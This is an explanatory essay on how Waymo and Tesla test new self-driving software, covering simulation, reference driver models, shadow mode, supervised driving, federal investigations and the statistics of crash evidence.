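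A closed-loop run also needs sensor data from places where no camera has been. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo obtained it. Test drivers staged most scenes on a closed track, using mannequins in the riskier ones, and engineers then changed the positions or speeds of the other road users to make the conflict more urgent. For scenes that were too dangerous for a track or needed a tram, Waymo generated all the data from models of each sensor's range, field of view and noise. It also repeated the entire test set in simulated light fog.

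The simulation also has to account for the software's delays, because a real car keeps moving while its software computes, whereas a simulator can pause. In simulation, Waymo gives each part of the software a delay that the part exceeds only 5% of the time on the road. A car travelling at 2 metres per second moves 20 centimetres during a delay of a tenth of a second, which matters when people's feet are close by.

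### Scene banks and the search for new failures

Engineers keep a fixed collection of test scenes, called a scene bank, so they can compare each candidate with the last on the same scenes. Kusano and colleagues describe how Waymo built its bank. Engineers start with a list of road layouts, road users and manoeuvres, combine these systematically, and drop combinations that can't produce a conflict. They then compare the remaining combinations with police crash records, video of human drivers' crashes and near-crashes, and the company's own drives.

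When Waymo prepared to expand from Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, to San Francisco, its engineers found that places with more than 20 pedestrians in a ten-second window were 50 times as common in San Francisco as in Chandler. They therefore staged scenes in which someone suddenly breaks away from a group into the car's path. They varied whether this happened at a crosswalk or in the middle of a block, whether the car was turning, and whether one person or several stepped out.

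A bank like this gets less informative with use. Whenever a car fails on the road, engineers add the scene and work on the software until it passes. After a few years, candidates pass nearly everything, and engineers can learn little from the pass rate about situations that nobody has thought of. To measure this gap, Waymo staff reviewed 419 events in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation predicted a collision initiated by another road user. The bank had no equivalent for 106 of them (25%). Of those, 46 involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in novel ways.

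A simple statistical formula estimates the chance that the next incident will be of a new type. Engineers sort *N* incidents into types and count the types that have occurred exactly once, *n₁*. The chance is roughly *n₁*/*N*, so with 400 incidents and 40 types seen only once, it is about 10%. Waymo's approval criteria contain a related idea. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking how often testers discover new kinds of scene with a high potential for injury.

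Engineers can use a program to search for failures before they happen on the road. They describe a scene by a list of numbers *z*, such as when a pedestrian sets off, how fast she walks and at what angle. The program runs the scene, records the smallest clearance *d*(*z*), and changes *z* step by step to make *d*(*z*) smaller. Without limits, the search soon produces useless results, such as a collision with someone who sprints at the car from two metres away. Engineers therefore restrict the search to movements that real people make with some minimum probability. They can also require proof that the car could have avoided the collision. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) applies a method called STRIVE to 158 recorded scenes. STRIVE produces both a path that brings another road user into conflict with the car and a matching solution that avoids the conflict.

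Waymo keeps such searches apart from its scene bank. Kusano and colleagues point out that if the program picks new scenes for each candidate, a change in the score may come from the scenes instead of the software. The company also replays large amounts of past driving with each new version, which can reveal unknown failures and regressions. None of these searches gives a crash rate by itself, since that requires knowing how often each scene occurs (a problem of rare-event sampling).

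### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Waymo's Collision Avoidance Testing covers emergencies that someone else starts, for instance by running a red light or stepping out from behind a van. Kusano and colleagues report the round of tests that preceded driverless service in San Francisco and central Phoenix, so their results describe software from 2022. Waymo runs all the scored tests in simulation because a round has to finish within several weeks of choosing a candidate.

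That round contained over 13,000 scenes, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist and the rest with another vehicle. Waymo ran each scene twice, once with the candidate in control and once with a reference driver model, and counted two outcomes. The first was any impact to the front of the car while it was moving. The second was any collision whose estimated probability of serious injury met a threshold, which was 5% between vehicles, 1.5% for a child on foot, and 10% for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Waymo set the threshold lower for children because its injury estimates didn't take age into account.

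Waymo sorted the scenes into 35 groups by type of conflict, and also into two broad groups, vehicles and vulnerable road users. The candidate had to do at least as well as the reference model on both measures in every group, so good results with lorries couldn't make up for bad ones with pedestrians. Scenes in which the model always or never collides can't distinguish a good candidate from a bad one. Engineers therefore slowed the model down or sped it up in fixed steps, and added scenes to any group in which this made no statistically significant difference to its collisions.

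The candidate met the standard, but Kusano and colleagues give no collision counts for either side, so it's unclear whether it passed easily. They do describe an apparent regression in one group of scenes, where a pedestrian crossed in front of the car. The candidate had more collisions in these scenes than the previous release. It braked earlier and harder, whereas the previous release had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian. Compared with the reference model, though, the candidate was only one collision worse, because the model's results had also changed. Waymo judged the new behaviour to be more conservative and didn't change it.

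That was probably the right decision, since a real pedestrian might have responded to a braking car. But the reference model's results changed because it takes over the candidate's approach to each conflict. If a new version approaches people differently, the standard changes too, which can hide part of any regression.

The tests cover only part of the stadium case. They check whether the car stops in time when a person breaks out of a crowd, but not whether it sets off too soon behind the last pedestrian, because then the car has started the conflict. In *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*, Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) likewise criticise virtual testing in general for centring on avoiding collisions and lacking a comprehensive way to judge good driving.

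### The attentive driver in the model

Waymo calls its reference driver model NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". It represents a sober person who is looking at the danger when it appears. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues concede that nobody drives like this all the time, since everyone sometimes looks away.

The model first needs a response time. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) notes that real traffic often has no clear starting point for measuring one, unlike a laboratory test in which a clock starts when a light comes on. When a woman in a group at the kerb turns her head, shifts her weight and then steps out, a driver only gradually stops assuming that she will stay put. Engström and colleagues at Waymo therefore mark *T₁*, when the first surprising evidence appears, and *T₂*, when the conflict is plain.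 The response time is *a* + *b*(*T₂* − *T₁*), with *a* and *b* fitted to recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. The more slowly the evidence builds, the later the model responds. Waymo can make the test stricter by lowering *a*, and it uses a lower value for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles.

Once the model responds, its deceleration rises at 30 metres per second cubed to a maximum of 8.3 metres per second squared, in a little over a quarter of a second. The simulator also runs versions in which the model brakes while swerving left or right, and counts the best of the three results as the model's, whereas a human would have to pick one manoeuvre without knowing how the others would turn out.

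Scanlon and colleagues tried the model on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler from 2008 to 2017. In 39 cases, the Waymo replaced the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. In three of these, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind and it could not have prevented the collision. In 20, it avoided the collision by ordinary driving, for example by slowing early. The other 16 required emergency braking or swerving. The Waymo avoided 12 of these collisions and the model avoided 10. The Waymo reduced the risk of serious injury by 93% and the model by 84%.

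The lead is small and comes entirely from junctions, where other vehicles turned left across the car's path. In the seven emergencies with pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming vehicles, both the Waymo and the model avoided every collision, so the study doesn't show which is better around pedestrians. Scanlon and colleagues (2026) formally published the paper in April 2026, with the same figures as in 2022. Waymo still uses NIEON, which Favarò and colleagues name as the company's internal benchmark for collision avoidance.

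The test result could change if the system were compared with a different model of a human driver. A United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping includes two models of a "competent and careful" driver, and Olleja and colleagues tested both on their 38 near-crashes. The first waits until the other car has moved 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane, takes another 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes only if a collision is less than 2 seconds away. It crashed in three cases where the human drivers had avoided a collision. The second model usually braked much earlier than the human drivers had. A driving system could easily outperform the first model and fall short of the second. Waymo fitted NIEON to human data, which is better than choosing thresholds by hand, but it also decides how strict the model should be.

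### The collision in Santa Monica

On the morning of 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. She had run out from behind a double-parked SUV. She was crossing in the middle of the block, according to federal accident investigators' preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo reported that her injuries were minor.

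Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting the girl. According to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both had braked as the NIEON model does, the car would have started braking about a quarter of a second sooner than the human. A computer could plausibly have that advantage, and it would have made the impact less severe. But peer review of a model doesn't cover its later use on a particular crash. The Robot Report noted that the 14 mph figure is difficult to verify because Waymo had not released a video. Missy Cummings, a former federal safety adviser, told Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that the company should share one, partly to show what the girl was doing before she emerged.

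Federal regulators opened an investigation on 28 January that covers the moments before she appeared. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) states that it will examine whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", and mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles, all during school drop-off hours. The car had just let out a passenger at the stop sign in front of the school, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision*. A human driver who had just dropped someone off there would have known that children might run out.

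NIEON can't be used to answer the regulators' question, because its modelled human starts at the speed the Waymo had chosen. If the Waymo had been doing 30 mph, the modelled human would also have started at 30, and the Waymo might still have performed better. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest that a separate model of earlier caution would allow further evaluation. The limit matters because, in their results, ordinary driving prevented more of the Chandler collisions (20) than emergency manoeuvres did (12).

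A rough calculation supports the same point for Santa Monica. Braking over a fixed distance reduces the square of the speed by a fixed amount. Waymo's figures imply a reduction of 17² − 6² = 253, which is the square of about 15.9. With the same braking from the same point, a car approaching at just under 16 mph would have stopped before it reached her. The published speeds are rounded, so the decimal is not reliable, but slowing by 1 or 2 mph beforehand might have prevented the impact. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* (2026) argues that the car had probably exceeded a 15 mph school limit moments earlier, although a different limit applied where it hit her.

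Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on automated vehicle safety, told Axios that a careful driver would have adjusted to the chaos of school drop-off and never needed a panic stop, or would have taken another route. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he objects to companies that call a crash unavoidable on physical grounds alone. In Waymo's defence, caution is easy to recommend after a crash, and a car that crawled past every parked SUV would block the streets. Developers should settle how slow is slow enough by measuring how careful drivers approach schools at that hour and holding the candidate to that standard.

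Newer driver models may help. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* describes active inference, in which a simulated driver has a preferred state, such as safe progress within the rules, and acts to stay in it. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025) applies this approach to human drivers. A simulated driver of this kind could in principle slow down before anything surprising happens.

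The same difficulty arises at the stadium. If the candidate creeps into a crowd at 2 metres per second and a boy trips in front of it, a comparison with NIEON will show whether it stopped quickly, but not whether a careful driver would have entered the crowd, because the modelled human starts in the same place at the same speed.

### Whether the simulator predicts the road

Waymo checked its simulator against a real car before each launch of driverless service. Staff recreated about 70 of the scenes on a track, with soft mannequins that the car could hit, and ran the same software there. According to Kusano and colleagues, the simulator passed if it produced at least as many collisions as the track tests and if, in most scenes, the simulated car was level with or ahead of the real one at each moment, so that it reached the danger no later.

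These conditions guard against a simulator that makes the driving look safer than it is, which is the more dangerous kind of error. They don't establish that the simulator is accurate, since one in which every scene ended in a collision would also meet the first condition. Tests with the mannequins can show whether the simulated sensors, brakes and delays are realistic, but not whether the simulated people behave like real ones.

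Running the same test again shows how much its results vary by chance. Messages between parts of the software can arrive in a different order each time, so a scene may end differently. When Waymo repeated its whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, the collision score for a group of scenes usually moved by no more than 1.5% of the number of scenes in the group, and the injury score by no more than 0.6%. Kusano and colleagues call this effect small, which is true for an overall pass or fail decision. It matters more when comparing single collisions. An average group had about 370 scenes, so 1.5% is between five and six scenes, and a difference of one collision, like the one in the regression described above, is well within that range.

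Engineers can run the important scenes many times. If a candidate hits a pedestrian in one run out of ten, a single run will miss the problem 90% of the time, but 20 runs have an 88% chance of revealing it at least once.

The hardest comparison is between event rates in the simulator and on the road. Some published safety figures mix the two. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* includes contacts that a simulation predicted would have happened if a test driver had not taken over. Scanlon and colleagues report 47 contacts in over 6.1 million miles in 2019, of which 18 happened and 29 were simulated. That is about one contact per 130,000 miles if the simulations are right, and one per 340,000 miles if none of the simulated contacts would have happened. Including them is the cautious choice, but it means that more than half of the total depends on what the simulator assumes other people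 would have done.

Favarò and colleagues list a predicted collision rate, based on both real and simulated events, among Waymo's approval criteria. They write that observations after release should eventually confirm such predictions, but they publish neither targets nor benchmarks. To judge the predictions, outsiders would need to compare the predicted rate for each release with the rate observed afterwards.

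A simulator that gets the rates wrong can still rank two versions correctly. Suppose it predicts hard braking in 12 of every 1,000 turns for the old version and 9 for the candidate, and the real rate for the old version is 20. If the simulator is wrong by the same factor for both, the candidate's real rate will be 15, still a quarter lower. That assumption is fair for a small change to lane keeping but poor for the stadium, where the candidate relies more on people giving way than the old version did. If simulated pedestrians give way too readily, the simulator will underestimate the candidate's hard braking by a larger factor than the old version's.

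### Learned world models

Engineers may soon be able to replace much of the hand-built simulator with a single network, called a driving world model. It takes the current camera image and a path the car might follow, and generates a video of what happens next. The model generates pedestrians' movements as well as their appearance, so engineers don't need to write rules for how pedestrians move.

Almost all recorded driving ends safely, partly because drivers intervene when it might not. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* tests two existing research models, Vista and GEM, that learned from such recordings. The researchers had each model continue 100 dashcam videos of real accidents from half a second before the collision. Vista produced a collision in 9% of the scenes and GEM in 12%. In the rest, the car often left the path the researchers had specified, or the gap to the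 other road user never closed, and sometimes the other vehicle faded away. A simulator with this flaw could make a candidate that drives into people look safe.

The researchers then trained their own model on ordinary driving and 6,194 clips of crashes, giving extra weight to the parts of the image that contained other road users. It produced the collision in 86% of the scenes. It also wrongly produced collisions in 8% of uneventful dashcam clips, compared with 2% for the other two models. None of the three exceeded 1% on a standard set of routine driving.

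Even a false alarm rate of 1% is high when real collisions are rare. If one test scene in 1,000 would truly end in a collision, a model with that rate and a detection rate of 86% will produce about 12 false collisions for every real one it detects, so engineers would have to review the videos before blaming the candidate. Pedestrians are also harder to direct than vehicles. In the videos, vehicles moved about 96% of the sideways distance the researchers specified, while pedestrians moved about 84%.

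Another test used the models to help choose between two planned paths in 200 difficult scenes from NAVSIM, a public benchmark. Choices made with the new model scored 0.783, compared with 0.637 for Vista. Perfect choices would have scored 0.959. NAVSIM scores short plans against recorded traffic that doesn't react to the car, so this result has some of the weaknesses of an open-loop score.

The researchers also took a van to a closed route in Wisconsin, where they moved a pedestrian dummy across its path on a wheeled cart. A human drove, and the researchers used the van's recordings to test whether each model would continue or brake. After the dummy had begun to cross, the new model selected braking at all 30 decision points and Vista at only 9. Before the dummy moved, Vista always correctly selected continuing, while the new model selected braking too early 3 times out of 30. The six trials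 involved one dummy at a time, far fewer pedestrians than in a stadium crowd. A robotaxi company could repeat the accident test on its own files by starting its world model half a second before each recorded contact with a pedestrian and counting how many contacts the model reproduces.

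## Trying the candidate on real roads before it drives alone

Simulated pedestrians do only what they were programmed or trained to do, so companies also test a candidate in the physical world before they let it drive alone. They stage crossings on closed tracks. They run the candidate in shadow mode, in which it computes what it would do on a real drive but doesn't control the car. They also let it drive in traffic with a human ready to take over. Of these tests, only supervised driving lets engineers see how real pedestrians respond to the candidate, but it also puts the public at risk of injury.

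### Staged crossings on a closed track

On a test track, engineers decide who crosses, when and how fast, and they can repeat the crossing with the old and new software. To imitate the stadium junction, they might hire thirty people to walk over a painted crossing in groups, then pull a soft dummy into the car's path. The car uses its real cameras, brakes and tyres, so the test can expose a camera dazzled by low sun or brakes that respond late.

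The main drawback is the small number of runs. If each takes ten minutes to set up and drive, a team completes 48 in an eight-hour day. A fault that appears in one run out of 50 then has a 38% chance of being missed that day.

Standard track tests are also very simple. *Testing predictive automated driving systems* (2022) criticises procedures that use one dummy at a time against an empty background, where the dummy is easy to detect. Testers mostly vary only the speed, the time to collision and the point of impact. Because the tests have to be repeatable, developers can end up fitting their software to them. A dummy also can't react, so testers don't learn how the car's driving affects other people.

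A test track is a good place to find out whether the car can stop, but not whether a crowd will make way for it. Thirty actors could partly stand in for a crowd, but they know that the car is under test and that somebody will probably stop it. By their tenth crossing, they have also learned how it behaves. No company can ask a child to run out in front of the car.

### Shadow mode and the outcome nobody sees

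In shadow mode, the old version or a human drives while the candidate receives the same live sensor data and plans a path. As in log replay, the candidate's plan doesn't affect what happens. But the candidate runs on the car's own computer in real time, and the car can save only the moments when its plan differs from what whoever is driving chose. Engineers can check whether the candidate detected everyone, whether people walked where it forecast, and whether it computed its answer quickly enough. They can do this in thousands of cars without adding much risk.

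When the candidate would have acted differently from the old version, the recording can't show what would have happened next. Suppose the old version is waiting at the stadium crossing, and the candidate would set off at 2 metres per second behind a group that has just passed. The car stays where it is. Two seconds later, a man with his son on his shoulders walks through the spot the candidate would have reached. If the car had set off, he might have seen it moving and waited, or he might have kept walking, and the candidate might have braked in time or hit him.

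In shadow mode, the candidate's choices also don't affect the images it receives next. A tenth of a second after choosing to go, it receives images from a car that hasn't moved, and it plans again from there. Shadow mode therefore can't reveal drift in which one small error leads to another.

More data doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the candidate would have set off earlier than the old version in 150 of 1,000 turns. In 120 of those, nobody came near its path over the next few seconds, and in the other 30 somebody walked through it. The candidate would have caused between zero and 30 conflicts in those 30 turns, depending on how many of the people would have waited for the car. Even the 120 quiet cases aren't certain, since a moving car might have changed where people walked. With a million turns, engineers could estimate the rate of 30 per 1,000 much more precisely, but they still wouldn't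 know how many people would have waited.

Researchers face the same obstacle when they test driving world models, because checking a model's prediction of what would have followed a different action requires knowing what really would have followed. Real driving yields only one outcome per episode, so the benchmark in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) uses CARLA, a driving simulator, to run each scene three times. In the first run, the car drives as it originally did while an event occurs, such as another car pulling out of a side street. In the second, it drives differently while the same event occurs, and in the third, it drives differently without the event. But the other car follows a fixed script, so the second run shows what the first car's camera would have seen but not how the other driver would have responded.

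If a human is driving, the comparison is also weaker because the human may be wrong. When an impatient driver pushes through the crowd and the candidate would have waited, the candidate's choice is the better one, but it still counts as a disagreement. Tesla has talked about shadow mode since 2016, but its claims for FSD v15 are about interventions and internal tests.

### What happens after a takeover

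In supervised testing, the candidate drives while a trained operator sits behind the wheel. Engineers can see how real people react to its decisions, such as when the car sets off a little early and a woman on the crossing hesitates. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* lists three contacts with pedestrians or cyclists from Waymo's supervised driving in 2019, one actual and two simulated. In each, the person ran into a Waymo that had stopped. Waymo concluded that its cars might have stopped in a way these people didn't expect.

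When a safety driver takes over, engineers can't see what the software would have done next, so Waymo simulates it. Engineers give the software the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with the recorded sensor data, and let it drive on in simulation. They then check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. If it does, they replace that road user's recorded movement with one generated by a model of how people brake or swerve to avoid a collision. If the two still collide, they estimate how severe the impact would have been.

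The model of how other drivers react matters even in a simple case. Waymo describes a car that slows for a pedestrian standing near a crosswalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian doesn't intend to cross, takes over and keeps going. In a simulation without the takeover, the car slows as the software intended, and the vehicle behind drives into it because the recorded driver had no reason to brake. With the model, the simulated driver behind brakes too.

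Engineers sometimes have to judge how well the other road user in a simulation would react. One night, a Waymo met a car coming the wrong way in its lane. In the simulation, the Waymo stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph, because the engineers assumed from the car's behaviour that its driver was too drunk or tired to react. That assumption seems reasonable, but it was a judgement. Waymo also used a single fixed response for each situation. It acknowledges that some of the simulated collisions would not have happened in reality, and that the simulations would have missed some real ones, for instance because a driver was looking away.

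Waymo used the software version that had been driving at the time. The newest version would have scored better, but engineers had already used the same incidents to improve it.

### Why takeover counts mislead

In simulation, less than 0.1% of the takeovers led to contact. There were 27 such cases, so there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers in 6.1 million miles, an average of at least one every 226 miles. Treating every takeover as a narrowly avoided crash would have overestimated the danger a thousandfold.

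The takeover rate also depends on where the cars drive. Suppose a system needs a takeover every 10,000 miles on freeways and every 500 miles in cities. If half its miles are on freeways, it averages about 950 miles between takeovers. If the company raises the freeway share to nine-tenths, the average rises to about 3,450 miles, and the same software appears more than three times as good.

Operators also differ in how soon they take over, and a company can lower the number of takeovers by telling them to wait longer. Even if the rate stays the same, the driving can get worse. At the stadium, operators might take over in 20 of every 1,000 turns with both versions, but with the old one they do it because the car is stuck and other drivers are honking, and with the new one because the car has come too close to someone's feet.

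Supervision also changes the behaviour that engineers are trying to measure. A careful operator takes over early, so the recordings contain fewer of the close calls that engineers most need to see. People crossing the road can see a human in the driver's seat and may try to make eye contact. They may also be more careful than they would be in front of an empty seat, if Millard-Ball is right that pedestrians will take advantage of cars they know will yield.

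### Test drivers and customers

In 2020, Waymo said its operators had good driving records and training in defensive driving. The company restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. It expected them to be better at avoiding collisions than ordinary drivers because watching the road was their whole job.

Tesla relies heavily on its customers for road testing. FSD was in an estimated 2,882,566 of its cars by October 2025, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). If a tenth of them drove 20 miles a day with the system on, they would cover 5.8 million miles a day, almost as much as Waymo's supervised cars drove around Phoenix in the whole of 2019. They would encounter a situation that arises once in ten million miles about every two days, whereas Waymo's cars had roughly an even chance of not encountering it all year.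 The customers' cars also have nearly the same hardware as Tesla's Model Y robotaxis, as IT之家 points out, so a pedestrian whom the cameras miss in one is likely to be hard to see in the other.

That is a strong argument for using customers' cars to find rare situations, but a weaker one for letting new software steer them, because shadow mode would find many of the same situations. Some failures surely arise only when the software is driving and are too rare for a few hundred trained operators to encounter, so customers would still be needed to find them. But the people on the crossing haven't agreed to take part, and the customers who are supposed to protect them have no special training.

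Customers also choose where to use the system. If a driver switches FSD off before reaching a crowded stadium, the trip adds no data on how the system handles crowds. Leaving out these harder stretches makes the average look better.

Better software may make supervision harder. Faisal cites an estimate for v15 of 50,000 miles between critical interventions, instead of 2,000. At that rate, a driver who covers 12,000 miles a year, roughly the American average, would have to prevent something serious about once every four years instead of every two months. If drivers missed 1% of those moments before and 25% now, their lapses would exactly cancel the software's 25-fold improvement. Nobody has shown that attention falls that far, but we can't rule it out from Tesla's intervention figure, which doesn't count the times drivers should have intervened but didn't.

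A human in the driver's seat is not always an adequate safeguard. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports on a New Jersey crash in which Tesla's own data confirmed that driver assistance was on, although the record doesn't show whether it was FSD or the older Autopilot. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the same ambiguity in further federal records, which were also heavily redacted. These cases can't be used to calculate a crash rate.

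### What investigators have asked Tesla

Federal investigators have been examining whether drivers get a fair chance to intervene. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's FSD either didn't detect that its cameras' view had degraded or gave a warning only immediately before impact, too late for even an attentive driver to do much. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*).

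The same document undermines part of the case for scale, which depends on engineers learning of failures quickly. The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to the agency on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the visibility check the next day. Tesla concluded that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. It also told investigators that limits in its data and labelling had kept it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes some may have gone unreported as a result.

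The other investigation concerns red lights, wrong-way driving and turns from the wrong lane. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) cites 80 complaints and reports. It asks Tesla to list every relevant test with its metrics and criteria, to assess for each crash whether an attentive driver could have intervened, and to give its engineering justification for releasing "beta" features on public roads. Outsiders would learn more about Tesla's testing from full answers than from anything the company has published. CBT News reported that the agency extended the deadline to 23 February 2026 after Tesla said it had to go through thousands of records by hand. If Tesla can't easily find red-light violations in its records, its millions of supervised miles are of limited use for measuring them.

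Seven people who used to label Tesla's recordings told Reuters that they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. The investigation, carried by Carrier Management (2026), also describes a "trauma team" that reviews near misses. According to TechSpot, the labellers had watched recordings of last-second takeovers and of cars that didn't slow in time for pedestrians. Their accounts are good evidence that such failures happen, but not of how often, since labellers see many clips that were chosen because something went wrong.

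In a letter that Senator Markey's office (2026) released in June, two senators objected to how Tesla counts crashes. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before, while the federal reporting rule uses 30 seconds. Suppose FSD lurches towards a crowd and the driver grabs the wheel, swerves, loses control and hits a wall eight seconds later. Tesla would leave that crash out of its statistics. The longer window is the safer choice for judging supervised software, though it will also include some crashes that were entirely the driver's fault. The senators also pointed out that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that would have reported it.

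### How Tesla removed the human

Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with human monitors in the cars. It began to remove them about six months later, according to HNGN's *Tesla Expands Service of Unsupervised Robotaxis To Entire Austria [sic] Metro Area* (2026). The change was apparently gradual, since Bonk was still unsure in August whether it was complete, in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). Fort Worth became the seventh city without monitors on 2 November, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). Tesla still uses supervising drivers in the San Francisco Bay Area because of California's rules, as Kothari notes in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*.

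Tesla put v15 in its driverless cars months before customers received it, though one would expect a new version to drive under supervision first. Customers' miles with v15 therefore can't have been part of the evidence for letting it drive alone, and their main contribution must have come from earlier versions. Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in July that the early builds had met all the company's internal test targets, but outsiders can't judge how much that means without knowing the targets. Starting with the driverless cars does have some merit, because the fleet is small and Tesla owns it, can watch it closely and chooses where it drives.

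Tesla's mileage figures are also hard to interpret. According to James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, its unsupervised total rose from 380,000 miles in late July to over a million on 3 September, an average of about 14,000 miles a day. On 2 December the company announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. If these were all unsupervised, the fleet had averaged 100,000 miles a day since September. A growing fleet of about 1,000 cars could have driven that much, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, couldn't establish whether Tesla had included supervised driving.

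Tesla's two-seat Cybercab has been carrying passengers since 3 September. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) confirms that it has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, so a passenger can't take over as a Model Y driver can. Evidence from supervised Model Ys applies to the Cybercab only if the same software sees, steers and brakes as well in the Cybercab as it does in the Model Y.

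### What carries over to an empty driver's seat

Supervised tests best predict how a car will handle ordinary driving alone. If a supervised car has passed thousands of bus stops without help, the same version should manage them alone on the same streets, because the operator wasn't doing anything. Results for detection and forecasting carry over for the same reason. Waymo's early driverless record is consistent with this but far too short to prove it. Its cars covered 65,000 driverless miles between January 2019 and September 2020. At the 2019 rate of one actual or simulated contact per 130,000 miles, the expected number of contacts was 0.5. There was one, when another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind.

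Small corrections by the driver can hide a fault. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) summarises a petition, taken up by federal regulators in October, which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis drive too fast past schools. The evidence consists of three videos, and the agency has only begun its evaluation. If the software has this fault, a customer who noticed children on the pavement would slow the car down without considering it a critical intervention, and a company that counted only critical interventions would not learn that the software needed help.

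If a camera or computer fails while an operator is supervising, the operator steers to the kerb. A driverless car has to detect the fault itself and stop somewhere safe. Engineers can test this by deliberately causing faults on a track. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* singles out such failures as a risk that needs separate analysis before Waymo removes the operator.

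At the stadium, the operator may help most after the car is already stuck. If people surround it, she takes the wheel and drives it out. A driverless Waymo has to get out by itself, perhaps with advice from remote staff, who can't steer it. Waymo's simulations cover only a few seconds after a takeover, which is long enough to detect a collision but too short to show whether the car would still have been blocking the street ten minutes later.

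## How much evidence a new version needs

Suppose the new version has made 1,000 supervised turns at the stadium without touching anyone. The old version has a similar record, and each had a few collisions in simulation. Before a committee can use these counts, analysts must work out how dangerous the new version could be and still get these results by luck.

### What a clean record shows

If contacts happen at random at an average rate of λ per turn, the chance of none in *n* turns is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn reaches about 3 (the natural logarithm of 20). After *n* turns without a contact, analysts can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 1,000 clean turns, the limit is three contacts per 1,000 turns. At that rate, a fleet that made 5,000 such turns a week would have 15 contacts a week, so 1,000 clean turns rule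 out very little. One contact in those 1,000 turns would raise the limit to 4.7 per 1,000, and two to 6.3.

The same rule applies to miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimates how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as people. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries and crashes are far more common, so the distances are shorter, at 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

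These are minimum distances, because real fleets will have some deaths. One death would raise the 275 million miles to about 435 million. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a company would need to observe (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a fleet would need to drive 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of demonstrating it (the test's statistical power), and 11 billion to have an 80% chance.

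Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety". For deaths, that is still true of any single software version, but fleets have grown enough for driving to provide useful evidence about more common events. When their report appeared, Google's test fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles in about six years. Waymo's driverless total rose from 220.6 million miles at the end of March 2026 to 271.3 million at the end of June, or about 3.9 million a week. At that rate, its cars cover Google's 1.3 million miles in under three days.

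At that pace, 275 million miles takes about 70 weeks. A company that released new software every four weeks would have updated its software 17 times by then. Waymo's total is already close to 275 million, but it comes from many versions, so it can't test the current one. The human death rate also includes deaths on freeways and among motorcyclists, while Waymo has driven mostly on city streets.

### Comparing two versions on the road

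Engineers usually want to know whether the new version is better than the old one. Say the old version has λ₁ events per mile, the new one has λ₂, and each drives *n* miles. On average, the two counts will differ by (λ₁ − λ₂)*n*. Chance will move that difference up or down with a standard deviation of about √((λ₁ + λ₂)*n*), because the variance of a random count equals its average. To detect the difference with 80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm, the average difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard deviations. Solving for *n* gives

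*n* ≈ 7.84(λ₁ + λ₂)/(λ₁ − λ₂)².

The table below applies this to three kinds of event. The two injury rates come from Waymo's figures to June 2026. The times are for a fleet that drives 3.9 million miles a week with every car on the same version.

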